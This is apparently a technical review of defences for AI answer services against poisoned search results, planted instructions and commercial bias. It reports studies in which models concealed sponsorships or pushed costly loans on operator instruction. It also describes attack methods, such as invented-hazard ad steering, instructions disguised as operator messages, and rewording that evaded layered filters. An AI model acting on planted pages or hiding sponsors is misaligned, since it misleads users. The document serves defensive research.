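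A source's accuracy is hard to estimate. Every service could use search rank as an estimate, and Shen and colleagues argue that attackers find it hard to reach the top. But their tests don't show that rank measures reliability. They reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, then placed the attack at ranks they chose. An attacker who writes a page to match the question may get a very high relevance score.

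Giving popular sources more weight is no safer. In the bookstore study, the ten stores that others copied most were much larger than average, but voting among them alone found the right authors for only 58% of books, which was worse than simple voting among all the stores. Schuster and colleagues found that models already favor newspapers with higher circulations and social media accounts with more followers, so weighting by popularity could count the same advantage twice.

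Weights can also become self-reinforcing. If a service estimates a source's accuracy from how often it agrees with the accepted answer, well-known sources that agree with each other gain weight and then help decide the next accepted answer. A small laboratory that correctly disagrees would lose influence. With ReliabilityRAG's sampling weights, a page at rank 50 would appear in at least one of the 20 groups for only about 2% of questions.

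Tang and colleagues argue that articles benefit from the reputation of the platform that hosts them, even though no editor has reviewed them. In one test, among network accounts with articles for the clients, 13 of 62 on Baidu's own platform were cited by at least one assistant, compared with 4 of 391 on Bilibili. The researchers advise services to consider the account's history as well as the site.

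It seems sensible to cap these weights and estimate them separately for each subject. A newspaper may be excellent on elections but poor on water chemistry. The service should also check some answers against evidence it didn't use to set the weights, such as book covers or laboratory measurements.

### When only one page is right

Every method that relies on agreement can reject the first accurate report of a change. Suppose one page reports that the maker of product A recalled a batch this morning. If the other pages don't mention recalls, ReliabilityRAG drops them for giving no answer and keeps the report. But if three older pages state that product A has never had a recall, they form the largest consistent set, and ReliabilityRAG discards the true report.

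RADAR, the system by Chen and colleagues, tries to let real updates through by remembering its last answer. Like ReliabilityRAG, it obtains a separate answer from each page and compares every pair. It then decides which pages to keep by minimising

E = Σᵢ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|

where yᵢ is 1 if it keeps page i and 0 if it doesn't. Sᵢ is high for a page that ranks well and agrees with other well-supported pages, so dropping such a page is costly. Fᵢ is high for a page that contradicts them, so keeping it is costly. Mᵢⱼ measures how strongly two pages agree and penalises keeping only one of them. A standard algorithm finds the exact minimum.

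The next time someone asks the question, the previous answer joins the comparison as if it were another page. Let π be the old answer's average agreement with the pages last time and L its average agreement with the new pages. The system's updated support for the old answer is

πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

If π is 0.8 and L falls to 0.2, support falls to 0.5. If nine of ten new pages still repeat the old answer, L is about 0.9 and support rises to 0.97. The memory can therefore help a service change its answer once most pages have been corrected, but it makes it harder for a lone correct page to change the answer.

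Chen and colleagues tested this on 500 questions, such as who is president of the United States, using search results from different years. Each result set had 50 pages. With DeepSeek and no attack, RADAR answered 74% correctly, compared with 71% for ordinary retrieval that kept all the earlier pages. With a planted instruction at rank 1, the results were:

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
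|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | 53.6% | 42.7% |
| RobustRAG | 61.3% | 18.6% |
| RADAR | 63.6% | 17.9% |

RADAR's advantage over RobustRAG was small here but much larger when the page contained false evidence instead of an instruction (63.6% accuracy versus 45.0%).

A version of RADAR without the memory answered only 54% correctly when nobody was attacking. The researchers attribute the 20-point difference to the memory, but the memory may not explain all of it. The version with memory also writes its later answers from short extracted answers, under an instruction not to correct them even if they seem outdated. The questions didn't state a year, so this instruction alone could have stopped the model from replacing a past year's correct answer with a newer one it already knew.

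RADAR's failures show the same weakness as the filter example. In one case, the correct answer changed from Barcelona to Real Madrid, but only one page with useful information reported the new winner. A planted page ranked above it, and the system discarded the correct page and kept its old answer. In another case, no false page was needed, because many pages named only one of the two winners of the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and the incomplete answer replaced the complete one.

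Tracking origins could help with some of these cases. Suppose B's maker admits that its lead figure was wrong and corrects its website, while the three affiliate reviews still show the old number. Counting pages favors the old figure 3–1. A service that had a record that the affiliates copied the maker could treat the correction as replacing all three. It would still need to confirm that the correction was on the maker's real website and newer than the reviews. A first report from a new source has no earlier origin to check, so the service may have to tell the user that one recent page disagrees with the rest.

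## Flagging sources that have a stake in the answer

Once a service counts copied pages as one source, two sources support filter B, its maker and a forum thread, while four independent tests favour A. But the maker earns money when people choose B. If the service stops treating the maker as independent evidence, only the forum thread supports B.

A source has a conflict of interest if it has a stake, financial or otherwise, in what the answer says. A conflict flag is a note of that stake that the service can show to the answering model, the reader or both. The service can flag a source without finding a false statement or suspicious wording, so flags can also help with promotional rewriting.

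### Kinds of stake

| Source | What it gains | Where the tie may show |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Sales of its own product | Company name, ownership of the website |
| Affiliate reviewer | Commission on sales | Disclosure notice, codes in links |
| Study funder | Results that help its product or cause | Funding statement, authors' employers and consulting work |
| Political sponsor | Votes, or support for a policy or government | Notice on an advertisement, ownership of a news site |
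| The answer service | Advertising fees, or sales of products it owns | Advertising labels, company records |

The answer service can favour a product without planting a page, because it gives the model its own instructions, which the user never sees.

### From page to flag

A service could check each source in five steps:

1. Identify the publisher and author, starting from the web address in the service's own records.
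2. Collect the ties that the source declares, such as advertising labels, affiliate notices and funding statements.
3. Look for undeclared ties, such as affiliate codes in links or a shared owner.
4. Decide whether the tie matters for this question.
5. Choose a response: label the source, give it less weight, require independent confirmation or exclude it.

The fourth step is easy to skip. Filter B's maker has little reason to lie about the size of the cartridge, but a strong reason to exaggerate how much lead the filter removes. An affiliate that earned the same commission on both filters would want the reader to buy one, but wouldn't care which.

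The direction of a claim matters too. In general, a claim is worth more if the source would have been unlikely to make it had it been false:

updated odds = previous odds × P(claim if true) / P(claim if false)

Suppose a laboratory would report that B is better than A in 90% of cases where that is true and 10% of cases where it is false. Its report multiplies the odds that B is better by 9. If B's maker would say the same thing in 100% of the true cases and 95% of the false ones, its claim multiplies the odds by only about 1.05. But if the maker concedes that A is better, the service should take that very seriously, because with these numbers the maker would concede only when A really was better.

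In the filter example, A wins whether the service counts the maker as half an origin (4 to 1.5) or excludes it (4 to 1), so the service may as well keep the maker's figures in the answer and say whose they are. Stronger responses matter more when no independent source has written about a product. For the invented Apollo-9 wristband, a rule requiring independent confirmation should have stopped the recommendation, provided the service could tell that the reviewers were fictional.

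An attacker could also misuse the flags. B's maker might publish pages claiming that A's maker paid for the four tests. The service should therefore base each flag on the source's own disclosures, its links or official records, and treat an accusation on another page as a reason to look further.

### How often sources declare their ties

Commercial sources often don't disclose their stake. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) cites a 2018 finding by Mathur and colleagues that about 10% of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest carried any disclosure. It also cites a 2020 estimate by Zarei and colleagues that 17.7% of influencer posts without a sponsorship declaration were sponsored.

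A newer count covers advertisements that reach AI agents directly. Agents often call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to request data from a server. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, contacted 101,363 open MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of them. They then examined 6,499 advertisements in the results that 226 servers returned, checking for five kinds of disclosure drawn from US and EU rules:

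| Disclosure | Share of advertisements |
|---|---|
| Names the advertiser | 30.0% |
| States the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Carries an explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Is separate from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| Explains why it was selected | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

The rates may differ for web pages, but the results point to a problem that any answer service could have. Disclosure rules are written for a person who sees the advertisement next to its label. When a model summarizes both, it can repeat the recommendation and drop the label.

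Medical journals make a source's stake easier to see because they require authors to declare their ties, but software that checked only the authors' employers would now miss most of these ties. The limbic's *Under the influence?* reports on a study of cancer trials in which 61.9% of first or last authors had declared a tie to the company involved. Across the three periods studied, the share who worked for the company fell from 28.9% to 4.4%, while the share with advisory or consulting roles rose from 18.4% to 46.4%.

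A service that flagged only declared ties would also penalise honesty, because it would give less weight to pages from affiliates who clearly disclose their commission than to pages from those who hide it. The service should therefore treat a page with no disclosure as having an unknown stake rather than assume it has none.

### Finding undeclared ties

Links are a good place to start. In the MCP census, 41.7% of the advertising links contained an affiliate code that software could read without opening the link. However, 64.9% hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the server operator's own site. EasyList, a blocklist that web browsers use to remove advertisements, matched only 4.5% of the links. These figures may overstate how easy detection is, because Pouryousef and colleagues found the advertisements partly by searching for affiliate codes and sponsored labels, and would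 have missed any advertisement without such traces.

Software can also look for signs of sponsorship in the text, but the evidence that this works is weaker. The ChildSafeAds contest used 3,360 sponsored passages from YouTube channels aimed at children, and entrants had to flag possible breaches of EU consumer law, including undisclosed advertising and inadequate disclosure. The best of 22 entries, from Steigerwald and colleagues, used models trained for the task and scored 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common flags equal weight. In the team's preliminary tests, small open models with a carefully chosen prompt but no training for the task scored at most 0.23, compared with 0.69 for the best trained method. Adding text from the promoted product's website helped more than adding the video's description or the channel's name.

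The contest organisers told every system that the passages were commercial, so the scores don't show how well software can spot sponsorship. Gui and colleagues came closer to testing that when they asked models whether social media posts were advertising. According to Steigerwald and colleagues' summary, the models did markedly worse on ambiguous posts and misread cues most often in hidden advertising, which is the kind a service most needs to find.

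A model can often read a scientific paper's conflict-of-interest declarations instead of guessing. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* applies this to research on whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. Trinoskey describes similar work at Ohio State University in *Large language model-assisted study examines conflicts of interest in clinical trials*.

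### Whether models discount interested sources

Language models can discount a biased source when the bias is obvious. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a formal account of how a rational listener treats advice. In that account, a speaker weighs the consequences of giving the advice as

R = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

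where R_L is the benefit to the listener and R_S the benefit to the speaker. λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The listener works backwards from what the speaker said. A recommendation from a selfish speaker with a large commission should therefore hardly change the listener's mind.

The researchers gave models advice about finance, property and medicine from 16 invented speakers, who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned from the recommendation. They checked how closely each model's opinion of the product matched what the formula predicted from the model's ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

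The match almost disappeared with real advertising. The researchers gave three models transcripts of 300 sponsored passages from YouTube videos, with brand names removed. No correlation was higher than 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised every correlation, but none above 0.31. The match was generally worse for longer transcripts.

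These correlations show whether a model's opinions are consistent with each other, not whether its opinion of the product is right, and the models are old. The contrast is still useful to designers because the prompt in the invented scenarios stated exactly what the speaker would earn, while in the transcripts the model had to work out the stake from a long sales pitch. A short flag next to each claim, such as "figures from the maker of B", should make the real task more like the easier, invented one.

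Flagging a source's conflict of interest could plausibly reduce manipulation of a retrieval-augmented answer, but no study has measured this effect. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with shopping agents. Pouryousef and colleagues summarise these as showing that sponsored tags can change which products an agent chooses. That change isn't necessarily an improvement, since the sponsored product may be the best one.

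Conflict-of-interest flags would be fairly simple to test directly. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) told models whether a medical abstract contained spin, meaning wording that makes a trial's results sound better than they are. An evaluator could similarly run the same questions and pages with a correct conflict-of-interest flag, an incorrect flag and no flag. The runs with incorrect flags would show how easily a rival could use such flags to discredit honest sources.

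### Advertisements aimed at agents

A page can sway an agent's answer without revealing any stake in it. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota et al., 2026) describes a seller who invents a substance, plants web pages that call it dangerous, and then states in a product listing that the product doesn't contain it. An agent that looks up the unfamiliar word may then rank every product without the same statement lower. The listing is truthful and doesn't criticize competitors, and the planted pages don't have to name the product.

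The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on lists of seven beauty products, supplements, jobs or rental homes. They gave the models an invented search result instead of publishing one, and measured how often the seller's item reached the top two. The search result steered the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro in most categories. It had little effect on GPT-5.4 and the Grok models, and sometimes made the item less likely to reach the top two. The models that were easiest to steer were also very likely to search for the invented word.

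When the researchers asked directly whether the substances and search results were real, most models almost always identified them as fake. But the models almost never called them manipulation while ranking the items. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at most 10% of its explanations. This suggests that a service should check suspicious claims in a separate step, because a model can miss something during another task that it would catch if asked directly.

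The service can't simply reject unfamiliar words, because a rule strict enough to stop the attack would also suppress many real warnings about new hazards. When models rated how real various terms seemed, they scored a genuine term that had appeared since February 2026 above an invented one 56% to 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Checking who owns the planted pages may not help either if the seller has hidden its connection to them. A service could instead check who benefits from the warning. If only one product on the list carries the reassuring statement, its seller benefits, and the service should look for a source unconnected to that seller before relying on the warning. Davidson and colleagues did not test this check. They recommend that platforms ban content designed to steer the agents that read it, but none of the 15 platforms they surveyed had such a ban.

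### How readers respond to disclosure

People sometimes, but not always, take funding into account when they judge research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed doctors abstracts of invented clinical trials and varied the stated funder at random. The doctors thought less of a trial's methods when the abstract named a drug company as the funder, although the methods were the same. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found science less credible after learning that it was privately funded. But in another randomised experiment, adding statements about funding and authors' conflicts of interest to trial abstracts made no clear difference to readers' confidence in the conclusions.

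Disclosure can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

An answer service shouldn't rely on a label alone. Readers can't tell from "This page contains affiliate links" how much to discount the page. It would be more useful to write that B's maker reports that B removes more lead, but four independent tests found that A does. The answer itself should also mention the stake, since readers seldom open the links below it.

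### When the interested source knows the most

People with a stake in the answer are often the best informed. B's maker may have tested its filter more often than anyone else. In medicine, companies pay for much of the strongest research. According to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*, 68% of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018 had industry funding. *A scoping review on weight loss injections and eating disorders* covers two randomised trials, both with industry funding, while the weaker case reports and observational studies had no declared conflicts. A service that excluded every interested source would have excluded both trials, the best evidence in that review.

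The objection is a good reason not to exclude such sources automatically, but the bias is real. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning clinical trials, cites a review of 75 studies in which industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research. If independent trials favoured a treatment half the time, industry trials would favour it about 67% of the time. That is a reason to give industry trials somewhat less weight, but not nearly enough reason to ignore them. Part of the difference might also arise because companies choose to test treatments that are likely to work.

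The funder's role can help a service decide how much to discount a source. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends that authors describe the funder's part in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. In one example, the funders had no role in the study or the decision to publish. In another, the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme helped design the study, analyse the data and write the report. The label "industry-funded" alone would not show this difference.

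The service also has to consider what a company hasn't published. Research on psychiatric drug trials, reported by Drug Discovery News, found strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that unfavourable results are less likely to appear. The researcher and an outside consultant recommended mandatory publication instead of ending industry sponsorship, because the trials depend on industry money. An answer service can't require publication, but it can look for registered trials without published results and tell the user about them.

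For the water filters, the service could use the maker's description of how it ran its tests but require independent confirmation that B beats A. If no independent test existed, it could still report the maker's figure, labeled as the maker's own. If the maker announced a recall, the service could report it after checking that the announcement was genuine. It would not need independent confirmation, because the maker would have no reason to invent a recall.

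### When the answer service has a stake

None of these checks helps if the service's operator is trying to sell something. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on an invented flight-booking site. The operator's instructions encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not order it to. The user then asked the model to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

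Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% of the time on average) than to users who seemed poor (49%). An evaluator who tested only one kind of user could badly misjudge the service.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, so fact-checking would not have caught the concealment.

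Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved pages can't stop it from following a sponsorship instruction from the operator, whom it has learned to obey. Ordinary quality tests may also miss the problem. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), telling models to include advertisements lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

People may also find advertising in a conversation harder to resist. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose sponsored e-books substantially more often when a chatbot promoted them than when the books appeared as ordinary search placements. When offered a dollar in exchange for their book, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they kept it, so it isn't clear that the persuasion led people to books they valued less.

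Users can make a biased recommendation less likely if they know what to ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open models, adding a short request to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
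| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The most effective request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone produced most of the reduction. The researchers did not test a request that asked only for a table.

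The measured rate of sponsored recommendations also depends on which model classifies the replies. The 46.9% comes from GPT-4o, which classified each reply by whether it recommended the sponsored flight. Two other models produced rates of 65% and 71% for the same replies. Under all three models' classifications, the request for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations.

The method should work best when the user can name a deciding fact that the service already has, such as price. If someone asked for the filter that removes the most lead, a neutral table could still list the maker's inflated figure for B beside the laboratory figures for A. The table would need another column showing who made each measurement.

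It also assumes that the user can compare options. In a further test by Maier and colleagues, a user in financial distress asked for advice from models instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The ten open models mentioned such loans in 95.8% of replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts come from a keyword search that would also have counted warnings against the loans, although a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare. Earlier, Wu and colleagues found rates above 60% for every model they tested except Claude 4.5 Opus, which promoted the loans at most 1% of the time.

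An operator can't always get a model to put users first by instructing it to. In tests by Maier and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. In the original study, similar instructions worked on many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often when given them.

A safer design lets the chat software, rather than the model, control how advertising is shown. An audit that Pouryousef and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT shows advertisements below the model's reply, separate from the generated text. For advertisements from outside tools, the researchers propose that each item carry structured fields stating whether it is sponsored, who the advertiser is, why it was selected and where its link leads. The chat software could then display these fields next to the item, whatever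 the model wrote. The labels would still depend on honest operators, although software could check them against the affiliate codes and redirects in the same results.

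## Testing the defences and combining them

Most results so far come from people testing their own defence, usually against attacks that predate it. An operator should want a harder test, because someone with a product to promote can read about the defence, change a page and try again.

### A test procedure

An evaluator of the water filter service could follow these steps:

1. Fix the attacker's goal, access and page budget. For example, the attacker wants the answer to recommend B, can post on a forum and question the service, and controls one page in ten.
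2. Run the attack with the defence off. If it rarely works, a low success rate with the defence on means little.
3. Run the same questions without an attack, with the defence on and off, to measure the loss of clean accuracy.
4. Tell the attackers how the defence works and let them revise their pages after seeing the answers.
5. Vary the number of planted pages and their rank in the search results.
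6. Record separately whether a planted page reached the model (exposure), whether the answer endorsed its claim (belief) and whether the answer cited it (citation).
7. Repeat the test on the model, prompt and search system that users will get, and again whenever one of them changes.

This gives four answers to each question, with and without the attack and with and without the defence. Dahal and Xiong recommend comparing all four because a defence can cause errors as well as prevent them:

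net reduction = share of false answers prevented − share of false answers introduced

TrustRAG, one of the defences they tested, filters out clusters of similar pages and has the model settle conflicts using what it already knows. With about one planted page per question on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies out of 100 but added it to 20 others, for no net reduction. When there was no attack, TrustRAG caused the attacker's answer to appear in 12 more replies out of 100. An evaluator who looked only at the increase caused by the attack would have seen it shrink by 12 points, entirely because the replies without an attack had got worse.

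The scoring rule affects the results just as much. Those counts include every reply that contained the attacker's answer. The researchers read the 40 replies that had changed and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 new errors. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, TrustRAG reduced the endorsement rate from 35% to 11%. By the same measure, a prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the rate to 61%.

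The judge needs checking too. Of 95 replies that people had also labelled, it gave a definite verdict on only 69, and its verdict matched the human label on 64 of those 69. Evaluators should read a sample by hand and report the unclear cases. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, suggest reporting the attack's success rate as a range, counting unclear cases as failures for the lower end and as successes for the upper end. In their own small test, 21 of 24 replies adopted the attacker's target and one was unclear, so the rate was between 87.5% and 91.7%.

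Qian and colleagues also recommend using the same denominator at every stage. In data they take from another study, an attack succeeded at retrieval in 91% of 200 cases, survived reranking in 62.5%, and reached its goal in the answer in 48%. Dividing 48% by 62.5% gives 77%, which is the success rate among pages that survived reranking and does not measure how well retrieval and reranking protected the user.

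Their other useful suggestion is a neutral twin, a copy of the attack page with the instruction removed and the facts left in. For the forum thread, the evaluator would test the service with the instruction and then with only the users' praise of B. The difference between the two recommendation rates is the effect of the instruction.

Small tests can easily mislead. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 40%, 40% and 70% on identical inputs in a ten-question pilot. Even if 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

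### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, some against planted instructions and some against users trying to get harmful output. Their automated attacks repeatedly revised their wording based on the system's responses. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition. The table covers defences against planted instructions.

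| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text | Over 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to obey only the instruction part | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on preferred and rejected replies | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
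| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the model without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

On fixed attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of attacks, and Meta-SecAlign 2%. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. An attack on StruQ counted as successful if the model produced a specified phrase, while most of the other tests required an agent to carry out the attacker's action.

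Many successful attacks contained no obvious command to ignore the user. Some presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task, and others imitated a message from the operator. Detectors could hardly flag such text without also flagging ordinary business messages. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. In a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

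These results are a worst case for an answer service. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources an attack would need, and their software received the detectors' confidence scores, which a forum poster would not see. However, the poster could test attacks on an open model with the same published defence and post only the version that worked. It seems reasonable to treat these defences as protection against careless attackers, which is still useful, and to assume that a determined attacker will eventually get past them.

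Other tests mostly gave similar results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes campaigns of 500 rounds in which an automated attacker tried to extract secret information. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds, then failed almost completely. They would have passed a test that stopped after 200 rounds. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, but the attacker typed directly to the model, and a known secret is much easier to detect than a biased recommendation. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defences tested against planted instructions more than half the time.

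A system can also have a low attack success rate and still be useless. *MINE* (2026) tested several defences on documents with two planted passages, placed far apart to evade the MINE defence's own filter. On the shorter documents, the system with the MINE defence answered 85% of questions correctly and let through 5% of attacks. MELON and another defence also blocked the attacks, but only by discarding the text needed to answer the questions, and accuracy fell to 10% and 6% respectively.

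An adaptive attack can be too weak to test a defence properly. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested three adaptive attacks, and none did better than the ordinary attack. One produced no planted text for 40 of its 72 targets. Running adaptive attacks on the undefended system first, as that study did, shows whether a later failure is due to a strong defence or a weak attack.

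### Seven defences under one protocol

RAG Security Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tested seven defences on the same questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions, with accuracy under attack in brackets. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o-mini judged that the reply gave the attacker's answer.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Planted instructions | CorruptRAG |
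|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% (27%) | 94% (2%) | 88% (4%) |
| Rewording the question | 62% (25%) | 93% (1%) | 83% (4%) |
| Perplexity filter | 60% (27%) | 94% (3%) | 89% (4%) |
| Filter for unusually large embeddings | 61% (27%) | 94% (3%) | 89% (4%) |
| InstructRAG, in which the model explains how the pages support its answer | 57% (39%) | 41% (54%) | 62% (37%) |
| AstuteRAG, in which the model first writes down what it already knows | 58% (39%) | 42% (42%) | 69% (23%) |
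| RobustRAG | 31% (43%) | 28% (39%) | 26% (46%) |
| TrustRAG | 5% (68%) | 3% (72%) | 4% (70%) |

The first three defences had almost no effect. RobustRAG did fairly well given that planted texts filled nearly all five retrieved places, far more than its proof allows for.

Zhang and colleagues found in TrustRAG's logs that it often removed all five texts even when every one was harmless, which undercuts its apparent lead over the other defences. The model then had to answer from what it learned in training, which works for old facts from Wikipedia but would fail for a question about a filter that the maker recalled last week. With no attack, TrustRAG's accuracy was more than 20% below the ordinary system's in most settings.

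The ranking also changes with the attacker's goal. When the planted text told the model to say that it didn't know, the attack succeeded 85% of the time without a defence, 53% with RobustRAG and 7% with InstructRAG. A company could use this kind of attack to hide a rival's product, so evaluators should include it.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the answering model. Without a defence, planted instructions succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 65% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and the benchmark used existing attacks not adapted to the defences, so its figures are better evidence that a defence fails than that it is safe.

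### True evidence for a different question

An evaluator should also test with pages that contain no false statements or instructions. Suppose the user asked about lead, and a page truthfully reports that B removes more chlorine than A. A model that overlooks the difference may answer B. A fact-checker would approve the page, and a contradiction check would find no conflict with the lead tests, because both can be true.

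In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often search agents make this mistake. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite benchmark questions so that the wording stayed close but the answer changed. In one example, the user asks which film officially won Best Picture, and the agent finds a page about the film that the presenters announced first. They checked that each new answer was right for the new question and wrong for the old one. Then they added pages containing the new question and answer to the search results and asked the agents the original question.

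Three agents each answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with three runs per question. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average across the 12 combinations of agent and benchmark. The next table gives the results on XBench, where the largest fall occurred.

| Model behind the agent | Accuracy, before → after | Gave the nearby question's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 69.3% → 52.0% | 27.0% |
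| GPT-5 Mini | 65.0% → 52.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% → 71.0% | 7.7% |

Tongyi and Gemini had similar accuracy without the added pages, so that accuracy was a poor guide to their resistance. In a sample of 100 runs each, both agents always saw excerpts from the added pages, but Tongyi opened at least one page in 74 runs and Gemini in only two. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43% to 52%, apparently because it sometimes used the nearby answer as a clue.

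The last column may overstate the effect, because the main results don't include how often the agents gave the nearby answer without the added pages. The fall in accuracy is firmer evidence than that column. The experiment also simulated search results instead of publishing the pages, so it shows what happens once an agent sees such a page but not how easily the page would rank. The page's format explains little of the problem. On GAIA, another of the benchmarks, Tongyi gave the nearby answer 23% of the time when the page presented it as a labelled answer and 19% when it appeared in ordinary prose.

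The researchers told GPT-5 Mini to keep the exact question in mind and state what each piece of evidence supported before using it. On XBench, this reduced the rate of nearby answers from 20.7% to 14.3% without lowering clean accuracy. But the added pages still lowered accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 12.0 without the prompt.

If the model misread the chlorine page, ReliabilityRAG would detect a disagreement but still choose the larger side. If B's maker published several true pages about chlorine, they could outvote the lead tests.

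### When two defences miss the same attacks

Since every defence misses something, operators naturally want to use several. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same attacks:

share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two filters each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, 4% of attacks (20% of 20%) get through both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 20% get through and the second filter adds nothing. An attacker who knows both filters will look for pages that both miss, so 4% is optimistic even if tests with ordinary attacks produce that figure. If each filter also wrongly removes 2% of honest pages, the pair removes between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

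TriShieldRAG combines three layers of defence. The first screens each page for warning signs. The second ranks the remaining pages by their source label, their agreement with each other and their relevance. The third asks three models from different companies for an answer and takes the majority answer. Mohanty and colleagues tested it with five planted pages per question and counted an attack as successful if the system gave the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, the layers reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

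The researchers then removed the copy of the user's question from the start of each planted page and gave the page an ordinary title. The first layer missed all 500 pages. On Natural Questions, the attack now succeeded 62% of the time with the full defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the figures were 85% and 86%. The changes did weaken the attack on Natural Questions, where its success rate against the undefended system fell from 79% to 56%.

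The other two layers failed together because both judge the retrieved pages as a group. In another test on Natural Questions, the researchers placed between zero and five of the altered planted pages among the five that the system read:

| Planted pages out of five | Attack success rate | Average agreement among the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 94% |
| 1 | 13% | 92% |
| 2 | 42% | 90% |
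| 3 | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 81% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% |

The models agreed with each other most when they were almost always wrong. Using models from three companies added little independence because they all read the same pages. Answering from each page separately would do better because each answer would depend on a different page. The test also favoured the defence by labelling the planted pages as poisoned, but the defence still failed.

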